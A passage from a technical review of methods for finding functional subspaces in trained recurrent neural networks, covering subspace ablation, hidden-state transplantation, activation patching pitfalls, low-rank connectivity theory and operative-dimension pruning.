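- **Invertible maps.** Q may also stretch and shear the space, within limits, so the directions need not be perpendicular.

The criterion for success is a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. It means that damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. This is stronger evidence than a single selective impairment, which might only mean that one task is harder and any damage impairs it first. The results below are for context-dependent integration, averaged over ten networks with an invertible Q.

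| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Saha and colleagues score a dissociation by taking the smaller of the two intended drops and subtracting the larger of the two side effects, with negative results counted as zero. Here the intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. The score can reach 1 in principle, but guessing gets half of these trials right, so accuracy can fall by only about 37 points here. A score of 0.28 is therefore about three quarters of the maximum for this task.

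In the last row, removing the residual makes both judgements worse by about 15 points. Some of the information they need therefore lies outside the motion and colour subspaces. Saha and colleagues leave open how this information is organised.

On this task only the invertible maps worked. Reordering units and rotating axes both gave scores near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50. The two-unit example above shows how this can happen. If the blocks must be perpendicular and motion gets (1, 0), colour gets (0, 1). Removing the colour block turns h into (m + 0.8c, 0), so the motion decoder returns m + 0.8c instead of m. An invertible map can instead use the decoded values m and c as coordinates. Setting c to zero then leaves (m, 0), the state that motion alone would produce.

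The main comparison used networks trained on eleven tasks at once. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh units, and others used softplus units, whose output is always positive and close to zero when their input is strongly negative.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
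|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible maps | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from ranking units by variance. For each unit, the researchers divided the difference between its activity variance in the two tasks by the sum. Units near +1 vary only in one task, and units near −1 only in the other. With a cut-off of 0.5 in either direction, 74% of softplus units were specialised, compared with 30% of tanh units. The ranking also identified the units each task needed in the softplus network, but not in the tanh network, where removing units that seemed specialised for one task harmed the other task at least as much. Searching for the best possible sets of units raised the tanh network's unit score only to 0.08.

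It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the tanh units that the network uses the same machinery for both tasks. Much of the machinery is separate, but it lies along directions that mix the units. (In the softplus network, the invertible map scored slightly below the rotation. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so this must reflect the search for Q and not the network.)

Q's flexibility alone is not enough to produce a dissociation. Saha and colleagues tested this in the ten context-dependent integration networks, where the learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled motion and colour targets scored 0.010.

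The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that share their main computation. One task, reporting the stronger of two stimuli, has a variant with a delay between them and another in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli. When the researchers tried to separate the basic task from either variant, the best score for any setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, because removing the shared computation from one task removes it from the other. The high scores for the eleven-task networks, by contrast, come from a single pair of tasks, chosen because they have nothing in common.

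### Keeping a subspace and randomising the rest

Removing a subspace shows whether it is necessary, and keeping it while destroying the rest of the hidden state shows whether it is sufficient. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, ran both tests on agents that navigate mazes. Each agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around it and must find a goal in a ten-by-ten grid. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it has learned about the maze. After a few rounds it repeats the same path, and its hidden state settles into a closed loop.

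Li and colleagues collected thousands of such loops and compared them with the paths the agents took. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each data set, along which the two sets correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation stayed above 0.7 for the first ten pairs in the trained agents, but dropped sharply after the third pair in artificial data made from random hidden states that produced the same actions. The resulting subspace consists of the dimensions of the hidden state that best match the agent's behaviour.

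For the intervention, the researchers took a hidden state from an agent that had already settled on its path, edited it, and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle on the path |
|---|---|
| No memory of the maze | about 250 |
| Complete state from a settled agent | about 50 |
| Top correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 |
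| Top correlated dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 |

The top dimensions were therefore enough to pass on what the first agent knew about the maze, and the other dimensions could not replace them. This is much better evidence than the correlations alone. The experiment does not establish Li and colleagues' further claim that the other dimensions are "causally irrelevant" for the task. They edited the state only once, at the start, and the loop attracts nearby states, so the network may have rebuilt the randomised dimensions within a few steps and then used them for the rest of the episode. Ruling this out would require randomising or clamping them at every step, as Saha and colleagues did with their subspaces.

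The same distinction matters for any negative result. If the dynamics quickly undo a brief push, we learn only that the network can recover from it. A direction that corrects errors may therefore seem unimportant in this test even if it is essential. A clamp throughout the trial (discussed later under weak weight modes) removes the chance to recover, but it is also a more drastic change, which makes the next problem worse.

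The analysis could also have missed low-variance directions. Li and colleagues reduced the hidden states to their leading principal components before looking for correlations, so they could not identify any direction discarded in that step as part of the important subspace.

### Pushes that take the state somewhere new

An intervention is informative about normal behaviour only if the edited state resembles states the network normally visits. This requirement is a particular problem when comparing directions with different variances. In the earlier two-direction example, the large direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a readout weight of 0.01, while the small direction has a standard deviation of 1 and a readout weight of 1.

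| | Large direction | Small direction | Ratio of effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 5 units | 0.5 standard deviations, output moves by 0.05 | 5 standard deviations, output moves by 5 | 100 |
| Push of 1 standard deviation | 10 units, output moves by 0.1 | 1 unit, output moves by 1 | 10 |

Pushing the hidden state equally far along each direction measures the network's sensitivity to each one, while pushing it one standard deviation along each measures how much that direction's ordinary variation matters. Both tests are legitimate, but equal pushes can make a low-variance direction look important when the network never moves far enough along it to have much effect. If the standard deviation were 0.01, a push of one unit would be 100 standard deviations. In a tanh network, a push that large could also saturate some units and change the dynamics. So it is best to report the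 size of a push in standard deviations and try several sizes, including some within the normal range.

The value used to clamp a direction matters. Setting activity along a direction to zero is neutral only if its average is zero. Softplus units are always positive, so their averages are not zero. Deleting a rotated subspace from a softplus network and converting back to unit activities can even make some units negative, which is impossible in normal operation. Clamping at the average over ordinary trials usually disturbs the network less.

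An edit can keep every direction within its normal range and still produce an abnormal state. Suppose a network stores an angle θ on a ring, with the hidden state at (cos θ, sin θ), and the average of each coordinate is zero. If the state is at (1, 0) and an experimenter clamps the first coordinate at its average, the result is (0, 0). Each value is ordinary on its own, but the hidden state is never at the centre of the ring in normal operation, so any change in behaviour might come only from the state being abnormal. Experimenters can check for this by measuring how far the edited state lies from the nearest state in ordinary trials. A safer edit is to replace the whole hidden state with one from another trial, which is normal by construction.

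Invertible maps can produce slanted blocks, and removing one can lengthen the hidden state, whereas removing a perpendicular block can only shorten it. In the two-unit example, m = −0.8 and c = 1 give the state (0, 0.6), of length 0.6. Setting m to zero gives (0.8, 0.6), of length 1. This effect can be larger when a map stretches the space more, so Saha and colleagues have good reason to limit the stretching and to compare their maps with random ones that stretch equally.

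### Dormant pathways

Patching is a common way to test whether a subspace carries a particular variable. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, then replaces the part of the first hidden state that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as though the input had changed even when the subspace does not carry the variable.

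In a hypothetical hidden state with two coordinates, the first holds a feature f, which is either −1 or +1, and the second is always zero. Nothing reads the first coordinate and the output copies the second, so the output is always zero. We can patch the state with f = −1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2, using the state with f = +1 as the source. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the patched direction is (1, 1). Adding that component to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1.

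The first coordinate supplied the information and the second supplied the effect, through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, so the patch only appears to show that the network uses f. Measuring the size of the edit would not reveal the problem, because its length is about 1.4, less than the ordinary difference of 2 between the two states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about learned edits in general, which can activate such a pathway without exceeding the natural scale of the activity.

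Patching the whole state does reveal it, since replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the output at zero. In one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on a transformer language model, patching a single direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. Simple recurrent networks are especially suited to this control because swapping the whole hidden state must make the network continue exactly as it would have in the other trial, given the same later inputs.

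Researchers still disagree about what to conclude from such a mismatch. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, but they ask for additional evidence that the network uses the subspace. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. A large effect therefore does not settle whether the network uses a direction.

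Patching a genuine direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, because changes along other directions can cancel its effect. In the earlier example of the selection vector, the input (2, 1) left no lasting trace because its two coordinates cancelled. Patching in only the first coordinate would leave a trace of 2, even though both coordinates vary in ordinary trials and the network uses both. An excess over whole-state patching is therefore only a warning, and the next step is to find which part of the edit changes the output. If no pair of ordinary trials differs along that part, the pathway is dormant. In the example with f, the second coordinate never varies, so the pathway through it is dormant.

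Ablation can activate a dormant pathway too. With f = 1, removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the state (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the output moves from 0 to −0.5. Deleting either coordinate alone changes nothing, but the direction looks functional because it has plenty of variance and deleting it changes behaviour. In a recurrent network this error can also grow, because a clamp repeats it at every step and the recurrent weights carry it forward. Before concluding that a direction is functional, one should separate the part that varies in ordinary trials from the part that affects the output, and check that removing the varying part alone still changes behaviour.

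## Low-rank weights and the activity they produce

Interventions on the hidden state can show which directions a network needs, but not how its weights produce activity along them. That is hard to work out for most trained networks. It is much easier if the useful part of the recurrent weight matrix has low rank, because a few numbers then determine the activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of the form

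W = gχ + m nᵀ / N

Here χ is a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N, and g sets its strength. The vectors m and n have one entry for each of the N units. The second term is a single weight mode with input direction n and output direction m.

### One weight mode, one latent variable

Suppose that g is zero and that evidence e(t) enters the network along a vector b. With time in units of τ,

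dx/dt = −x + m (n·r)/N + b e(t)

The recurrent weights can only push x along m, and the input can only push it along b. If x starts at zero, it therefore stays in the plane of these two vectors, and we can write x = κm + fb. Matching the terms along each vector gives

df/dt = −f + e(t)

dκ/dt = −κ + (n·r)/N

The coordinate f is just a smoothed copy of the evidence. The latent variable κ is a single number that describes everything the recurrent weights contribute. To see what controls it, make the units linear, so that r = x. Then

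dκ/dt = −(1 − σ_nm) κ + σ_nb f

where σ_nm = n·m/N and σ_nb = n·b/N are overlaps between pairs of vectors.

The overlap of n with m, σ_nm, sets how long κ lasts. If it is 0, κ decays as fast as a single unit does. At 0.9 κ lasts 10 times as long, and at 0.99 it lasts 100 times as long. At 1 it does not decay, and the network has a line attractor along m. The overlap of n with b, σ_nb, sets how strongly the evidence drives κ. If n is perpendicular to b, the evidence does not affect κ, however strongly it drives the units. Under constant evidence, κ settles at σ_nb/(1 − σ_nm) times the evidence, so a longer memory also raises the final level. In the terms of the fixed-point analysis, m is the direction of the line and n is the selection vector.

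If σ_nm exceeds 1, the activity of a linear network grows without limit. Saturating units stop the growth, because their slope falls as their activity rises. When the network is very large and the entries of the vectors are jointly Gaussian, the only change to the equation for κ is that the average slope of the units multiplies both overlaps. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) uses an S-shaped function similar to tanh, whose average slope is 1/√(1 + πΔ/2), where Δ is the mean squared activation across units.

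If there is no input and the entries of m have a mean square of 1, then Δ = κ². With an overlap of 2, a non-zero κ can stay constant only if twice the average slope equals 1. This requires 1 + πκ²/2 = 4, so κ is about +1.38 or −1.38. The state at zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable. The network can therefore store one bit. Ger and Barak trained a rank-one network to do this on a flip-flop task with a single input line.

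Restoring the random matrix adds activity in all the other directions. This activity flattens the average slope, which reduces κ, and it becomes chaotic if g is large enough. The average input to each unit still follows m and the external input, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic could design networks by choosing the vectors. To make a network produce an output for stimulus A but not for stimulus B, they set n to the input pattern of A and m to the readout weights. Both stimuli produce large, varied responses in single units, but only the activity along A's pattern is functional, because it drives κ. B's pattern is perpendicular to n, so B leaves κ and the output near zero.

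### Adding more modes

With r modes, the average activity lies in a space of r + 1 dimensions, one for each m vector and one for the input. Adding a second mode also expands what the network can compute. In a rank-one network that detects a noisy stimulus, for example, σ_nm sets both how long the network averages the evidence and how strong the stimulus must be to trigger a response, so a longer averaging time means a lower threshold. A rank-two network can set the averaging time and the threshold independently.

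Two modes are also enough for a version of context-dependent integration. In Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's design, each mode reads one of the two stimulus features, and both drive the readout. The context signal enters along a direction that m and n share in one of the modes. This shifts the threshold for responding to each feature, so the same stimulus can trigger a response in one context but not the other. The network needs no additional mechanism to average evidence over time, because two modes with equal overlaps produce an approximate ring attractor, along which the state moves slowly.

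### Variance that the overlaps leave free

Ger and Barak extended the theory to learning. In a linear rank-one network with readout weights w, only four overlaps affect the output: n with m, n with b, w with m, and w with b. Six other quantities affect how the network learns but not its output. These are the overlap of b with m, the overlap of w with n, and the squared lengths of all four vectors. Two networks that matched on the first four quantities but not on the other six gave identical outputs before training, even with noisy inputs. During training, the loss of one network stalled on a plateau, while the loss of the other did not.

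The squared length of m also determines how much the activity varies along m. Suppose we add to m a vector three times as long, perpendicular to m, n, b and w. None of the four overlaps changes, so in a linear network κ and the output stay the same. But m is now √10 times as long, so the activity variance along it and the mode's weight variance are both ten times as large. Both variances can therefore grow without limit while the network's function stays the same. Saturating units limit this growth, because a longer m raises Δ and lowers the average slope, which changes the output.

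### What training adds to the weights

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose their low-rank weights by hand. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, tested whether ordinary training produces anything similar. They trained 256-unit tanh networks on three tasks: a two-bit flip-flop, a context-dependent decision, and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. Training could change every weight. They then split the final matrix into its random starting value and the change:

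W = W₀ + ΔW

When W₀ was zero, the two, four and six strongest modes of ΔW were enough for the three tasks respectively. When W₀ was random, bringing the loss below 5% of its initial value took between 2 and 10 modes.

A linear network shows why ΔW has so few modes. Suppose it receives a constant input along b and must bring its output to a target. If training starts from W₀ = 0, the first step of gradient descent changes W by an amount proportional to

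(target − output) · w bᵀ

The first step adds a single mode that reads the input and writes to the readout, much like the one Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose to distinguish A from B. Later steps only add other combinations of w and b, so the rank of ΔW never exceeds two. With a random W₀, the first step is still a single mode, but W₀ changes its two vectors.

ΔW therefore depends on W₀, and the trained network needs both. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW unchanged, performance dropped sharply unless W₀ was very weak. This dependence is a problem for applying Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's theory directly to trained networks, because they assume that the random and structured parts are independent. A low-rank change also does not make the whole network low-rank, because W₀ makes up most of W in a large network.

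How much training reshapes the weights depends on the training as well as the task. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) introduced a parameter that controls this, from one extreme where the recurrent weights stay random to another where learning restructures them to represent the task. When Clark and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a macaque's muscle activity during reaching, networks with relatively little restructuring best matched its motor cortex. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) examines whether a few components can describe the weights over the whole course of learning, not only the change from start to finish. Some tasks may need more modes than these results suggest. Path integration, which Hawes and Nolan studied, is a likely example (discussed later under weak weight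 modes).

### Strong weights with weak activity

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjecture that the low-dimensional structure in W determines both the low-dimensional dynamics and the computation. One way to test this is to cut a trained matrix down to its strongest modes, as the next section describes. However, Wan and Rosenbaum (2026) show in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* that a strong weight mode can produce weak activity.

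Their first example is a linear network with

W = c u uᵀ + a random matrix of strength 0.5

where u is a vector of length one and c = −10. The first term is a weight mode of strength 10, while the random part has no mode much stronger than 1. The strongest mode therefore has about a hundred times the weight variance of any other. We might expect it to dominate the activity.

Leave out the random part and hold the input constant. Write x_u for the state's component along u and i_u for the input's. When the state settles,

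0 = −x_u + c x_u + i_u

x_u = i_u / (1 − c) = i_u / 11

The mode has no effect perpendicular to u, so the state there settles at the value of the input. An input along u should therefore produce a response one eleventh as large as the response to an equally strong input perpendicular to u. If the input varies equally in all directions, the variance along u should be 1/11² = 1/121 of the variance along any perpendicular direction.

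In Wan and Rosenbaum's simulations, the response to an input along u was more than 11 times smaller than the response to a random input. The variance along u was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction. The calculation gives a factor of 121, but it ignores the random weights and treats the input as constant. The principal component with the least variance pointed within 8 degrees of u, so activity varied least almost exactly along the strongest weight mode. Wan and Rosenbaum call this low-rank suppression.

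The activity is weak because the mode cancels most of the input. If the input along u is 1, the mode feeds back −10/11 and the state settles at 1/11. The mode's contribution has a variance of 100 × 1/121, or 0.83 times that of the input, but the two nearly cancel. Multiplying a mode's squared strength by the variance of its input, as in the first section, correctly gives the size of its contribution, but not whether that contribution adds to the rest of the activity or cancels it.

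Deleting this mode would raise the variance along u about 121-fold. Ranking directions by activity variance would put u last, even though the network's response to inputs along u depends almost entirely on this mode. Whether deleting the mode also changes the network's behaviour depends on the readout and the task.

The same equation gives long memories in low-rank theory. For c u uᵀ, the overlap of the mode's input and output directions is c, so activity along u decays at a rate of 1 − c. An overlap of 0.9 makes the response 10 times as large and 10 times as long, while an overlap of −10 makes it one eleventh as large and one eleventh as long. A very strong mode of this symmetric form must be negative, because the activity would grow without limit if c were above 1.

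### When the strong mode does dominate

Wan and Rosenbaum then changed a single thing, the direction from which the mode reads:

W = c u vᵀ + a random matrix of strength 0.5

Here u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one, and c is still −10. The mode is just as strong as before, but it is highly non-normal. It reads along v and writes along u, and because it does not read what it writes, it cannot cancel its own effect. Without the random part, the state settles at

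x = i + c (v·i) u

The input's component along v reappears along u, ten times as large and with its sign reversed. If the input has variance 1 in every direction, the variance along u is 1 + 10² = 101.

| | c u uᵀ | c u vᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the strongest weight mode | about 10 | about 10 |
| Calculated variance along u, relative to a random direction | 1/121 | 101 |
| Simulated variance along u, relative to a random direction | less than 1/132 | about 100 |
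| Largest principal component | no dominant one | over 40% of the variance |

In the second network, no other principal component explained as much as 2% of the variance. The two weight matrices have the same distribution of singular values, so we cannot tell from the strengths of the weight modes alone whether the activity will be low-dimensional. We also need to know how the input directions of the strong modes align with their output directions.

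The second network can also suppress an input, but only a carefully chosen one. If the input is u + 0.1v, the mode turns the 0.1 along v into −1 along u, which cancels the input along u and leaves only 0.1v. In the full simulation, Wan and Rosenbaum also adjusted the input for the random weights, and the response was more than 13 times smaller than the response to a random input.

### The EP condition and its limits

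What decides between the two cases is whether the strong part of W is an EP matrix, meaning that its input directions and its output directions span the same space. The matrix u uᵀ has this property and u vᵀ does not. Every normal matrix is EP, but some non-normal matrices are too. Take two perpendicular directions and let the strong part of W act on them as

[[0, 10], [−5, 0]]

This matrix is non-normal. Its first mode maps the second direction to the first with strength 10, and its second mode maps the first direction back to the second with strength 5 and the opposite sign. Each mode's output is the other's input, so they form a negative feedback loop. The activity settles at (i₁ + 10i₂)/51 along the first direction and (i₂ − 5i₁)/51 along the second. For an input with variance 1 in every direction, the variances of the settled activity are 0.039 and 0.010, so the network suppresses both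 directions. Non-normality is therefore not enough for a strong mode to dominate the activity.

The activity can be high-dimensional even if the strong part is not fully EP. Wan and Rosenbaum proved that it is high-dimensional as long as no combination of the strong output directions is nearly perpendicular to all the strong input directions. They could not prove the converse, that the activity is always low-dimensional when such a combination exists, but all their simulations were consistent with it.

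The proof assumes that

- the network stays near a stable equilibrium, with no eigenvalue of W close to 1;
- a few singular values of W grow without limit as the network gets larger, while the rest stay moderate;
- the network receives outside input that is itself high-dimensional, and that (in the simplest version of the proof) changes slowly.

The first assumption excludes line attractors and networks that store a bit in two stable states, so Wan and Rosenbaum's results do not contradict the theory of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic. In Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's networks, the structured mode has moderate strength at any network size, and much of its function comes from an overlap near or above 1. Wan and Rosenbaum's results apply to circuits that respond to a stream of input but do not store it for long. For nonlinear units, the relevant matrix is the linear approximation at the equilibrium,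 whose strong directions can differ from those of W.

One such circuit may be the cerebral cortex. Each cortical neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, which gives a network two very strong modes. Both modes read and write only the average activity of the excitatory and inhibitory populations, so the strong part is EP. In a simulation of such a network, an input that was uniform within each population produced a response more than 13 times smaller than a random input did. Excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled, as they do in many recordings.

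### Few latent variables, many dimensions

In Wan and Rosenbaum's networks, high-dimensional activity comes from high-dimensional input. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that produces such activity with no input and a rank-two weight matrix. Each unit has a random angle θ on a ring, and the weight from unit j to unit i is proportional to cos(θ_i − θ_j − 45°). A unit's firing rate is 1 if its activation is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

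Because W has rank two, two latent variables describe all the activations. In a very large network, and with suitably scaled weights, they obey

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + (κ₁ − κ₂)/|κ|

dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + (κ₁ + κ₂)/|κ|

where |κ| is the length of the vector (κ₁, κ₂). This length changes at a rate of 1 − |κ|, so it settles at 1, and the point (κ₁, κ₂) then goes round a circle at a constant speed. The activations therefore occupy exactly two dimensions.

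The firing rates, however, spread across many dimensions. At any moment, the half of the ring nearest the current angle is on and the other half is off, so each unit's rate is a square wave in time. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of its basic frequency (1, 3, 5 and so on), with variances in proportion to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on. Each frequency takes up two principal components. The first two components hold 81% of the variance, but it takes nine to reach 95% and about forty to reach 99%. In an infinitely large network, the rates occupy infinitely many dimensions, although their path is still a simple loop.

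In this network, the first two principal components of the firing rates span the same plane as the two input directions of W, so W maps the other 19% of the variance to zero. Removing that variance at every step would leave the latent dynamics unchanged. But a readout could still use it, for example to produce a sine wave at three times the basic frequency, so whether it is functional depends on the output the task requires.

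A long tail of principal components also does not reveal how many latent variables produced it. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that for d latent variables the variance of the nth component falls as n^(−α), with

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

Here p is 0 for units that switch on abruptly and 1 for units whose rate rises linearly above a threshold. Two latent variables with p = 0 give α = 2, as do four latent variables with p = 1.

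To address this ambiguity in real recordings, Schmutz and colleagues predicted the activity of some neurons in the mouse visual cortex from that of others, using a few latent variables followed by a nonlinearity. These were enough to predict responses to moving gratings and spontaneous activity, but not responses to natural images. High-dimensional recordings can therefore come from either kind of dynamics, even in the same brain area.

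A network can also use a different set of latent variables for each task. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) models a network whose weights are the sum of many low-rank matrices, one per task, with almost no overlap between tasks. The tasks still interfere, because activity in one lowers the average slope of the units, which all the tasks share. When there are two tasks, the stronger one suppresses the other, but with enough tasks, none dominates and the activity fluctuates irregularly. The paper describes this activity as chaotic, which reviewers questioned. Slightly strengthening one task's weights is enough to select that task. The activity is then low-dimensional during any one task but high-dimensional across all of them, so the measured dimension depends on how many tasks the recording covers.

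Low-dimensional and high-dimensional activity can also coexist in one network. Clark and Beiran (2024) modelled several brain regions with random connections inside each region and low-rank connections between them. In this model, activity within a region fluctuates in many dimensions, but the signals between regions occupy only a few.

Real circuits may have far more modes than these models. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the connections between 18,028 neurons in the central brain of a fruit fly. The effective number of weight modes was 0.18 times the number of neurons, much lower than the 0.5 for a random matrix but still more than 3,000 modes. Their theory therefore lets the rank grow in proportion to the size of the network. When the modes' input and output directions are independent, the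 dimension of the activity depends only on the overall variance and effective rank of the weights.

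## Finding functional weight directions by removing them

Removing part of W and running the network again tests whether the task depends on that part. The test is needed because a weight mode's strength does not determine how much activity it produces, and neither quantity determines whether the task depends on the mode. In 2022, Krause and colleagues did this for 40 networks of 100 tanh units, half trained on context-dependent integration and half on sine generation. All weights were trainable. The trained matrices had high rank although the activity was low-dimensional, so it was unclear how much of W the networks used.

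### Keeping the strongest weight modes

The simplest way to reduce W is to keep its k strongest modes and delete the rest:

W_k = s₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + … + s_k p_k q_kᵀ

Krause and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 100 and measured the mean squared error of the output. They counted a reduced network as matching the original if its error was at most four times the original's. In their example networks, matching the original took 88 modes for context-dependent integration and 86 for sine generation.

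By these numbers, the networks seem to need nearly all of W. But as k rose, the error jumped at particular ranks instead of falling steadily, and these ranks differed from network to network. In one integration network, the first 60 modes closely reproduced the original paths on two types of trial, one for each choice. Adding the 61st mode sent the state to the endpoint for the second choice on both types, even though it made the approximation to W more accurate.

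To find the cause, the researchers switched off the inputs and the noise, started both reduced networks at the slow points of the full network, and let them run briefly. Their paths differed substantially only in the region the state crosses at the start of a trial. The extra mode turned the state towards the wrong endpoint there, and the dynamics elsewhere could not bring it back.

Such a small local change can decide the outcome if the state is near a boundary between the two choices. The unstable fixed point that Marraffa and colleagues found between the two choices is such a boundary. A one-dimensional system with the same arrangement is

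dz/dt = z − z³

which has stable fixed points at −1 and +1 and an unstable one at 0. From z = 0.05, the state goes to +1. If a change in the weights moves it by −0.1 at the start, it is at −0.05 and goes to −1 instead, so a shift of 0.1 changes the final state by 2. The same shift at the end of the trial moves the state from 1 to 0.9, and it returns to 1. This probably explains the jump at rank 61, although nobody seems to have tested it in that network.

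The jump also shows why truncation is a poor test of individual modes. The full network contains the 61st mode and works, so that mode did harm only when modes 62 to 100 were missing. Truncation tests each mode in a differently damaged network, so the size of a jump does not measure what the mode does in the intact network.

### The algorithm for operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues concluded that it is better to judge a direction by its effect on the next state than by the final error. They call the directions that most affect the next state operative dimensions. The version for output directions, called column dimensions, works as follows.

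1. Run the network under each task condition, average the paths over 20 noisy trials, and sample states at regular intervals. For context-dependent integration, there were eight conditions, defined by the context, the choice and whether the two streams of evidence agreed. Fifteen states from each gave 120 samples.
2. Take a vector a of length one and remove it from the output side of W, which gives Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW). The recurrent weights can then no longer push the state along a.
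3. From a sampled state, run the full and the reduced network for one step without noise. The effect of the removal is the distance between the two results, Δf = |x_(t+1) − x̂_(t+1)|.
4. Find the a with the largest Δf, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on.
5. Multiply each direction by its Δf and collect the results from all the samples as the columns of a matrix L. The left singular vectors of L, in order of singular value, are the global operative dimensions d₁, d₂ and so on.

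The reduced matrix is then

W_k = (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + d_k d_kᵀ) W

Removing a direction from W is a milder intervention than clamping the activity along it, because the external input can still move the state in that direction. For input directions (row dimensions), the formula is instead Ŵ = W − (Wa)aᵀ, so that activity along a has no effect through the recurrent weights.

The table gives the number of directions needed to match the original performance. The first column is for the two example networks, and the others are averages over 20 networks per task.

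| | Strongest weight modes | Column dimensions | Row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine generation | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The error also changed smoothly as dimensions were added. The method worked on a harder task too, in which a 200-unit network received the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and had to name the digit. The full network was right 94% of the time. Matching that accuracy took more than 175 of the strongest weight modes, whereas 58 column dimensions were enough to reach 95% of it.

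The reduced networks reproduced both the output and the path of the hidden state. In the linear approximations around slow points, a few column dimensions kept the slowest eigenvalue and its right eigenvector close to their original values, and a few row dimensions did the same for the left eigenvector. In the integration networks, the right eigenvector is the direction of the line attractor and the left eigenvector is the selection vector. Quickly decaying patterns recovered their original form only when nearly the whole matrix had been restored. Krause and colleagues conclude that the rest of the connectivity "plays essentially no role in solving the task at hand".

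### What the column version computes

Steps 2 to 4 have an exact solution for these networks. The leak and the external input are the same with W and Ŵ, so they cancel when we subtract one next state from the other:

x_(t+1) − x̂_(t+1) = (dt/τ)(W r − Ŵ r) = (dt/τ) a (aᵀ W r)

Since a has length one, the size of the change is

Δf = (dt/τ) |aᵀ W r|

The vector W r is the recurrent drive, the total input the state receives through the recurrent weights at that moment. Δf is largest when a points along W r and zero for every direction perpendicular to W r. Each sampled state therefore supplies exactly one direction. Krause and colleagues also derive this result and use it to replace the search in step 4 with a single matrix multiplication.

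The direction W r/|W r| has Δf = (dt/τ)|W r|, so multiplying the two in step 5 gives (dt/τ) W r. For samples r₁ to r_P,

L = (dt/τ) [W r₁, W r₂, …, W r_P]

The left singular vectors of a matrix of data points are the principal directions of the data, calculated without subtracting the mean. The column dimensions are therefore the directions along which the recurrent drive has the largest mean square. The method still essentially ranks directions by variance, but it uses the variance of the recurrent drive instead of that of the weights or the activity.

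It makes sense to keep the mean because a constant drive still moves the state. Suppose the drive is (3, 1) at half of the sampled states and (3, −1) at the other half. Its variance is 0 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so ordinary principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean, would discard the first direction. But the weights push the state by 3 along that direction at every step, and removing the push would change the whole trial. The mean squares are 9 and 1, so the operative dimensions rank the first direction above the second.

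We can now compare the method directly with truncation. The matrix W_k built from column dimensions minimises

Σ_j |W r_j − W_k r_j|²

over all matrices of rank k, so no other matrix of that rank reproduces the drive at the sampled states more accurately. Truncation minimises the squared error in the entries of W. This would amount to the same thing if the activity were equally strong in every direction of state space. In these networks it is mostly confined to fewer than ten directions, so many of the 88 modes probably serve to reproduce responses to activity that hardly ever occurs. In the first section's example of a strong mode with almost no input and a weak mode with plenty, truncation keeps the strong one, while the operative dimensions favour the weak one, which contributes more to the drive.

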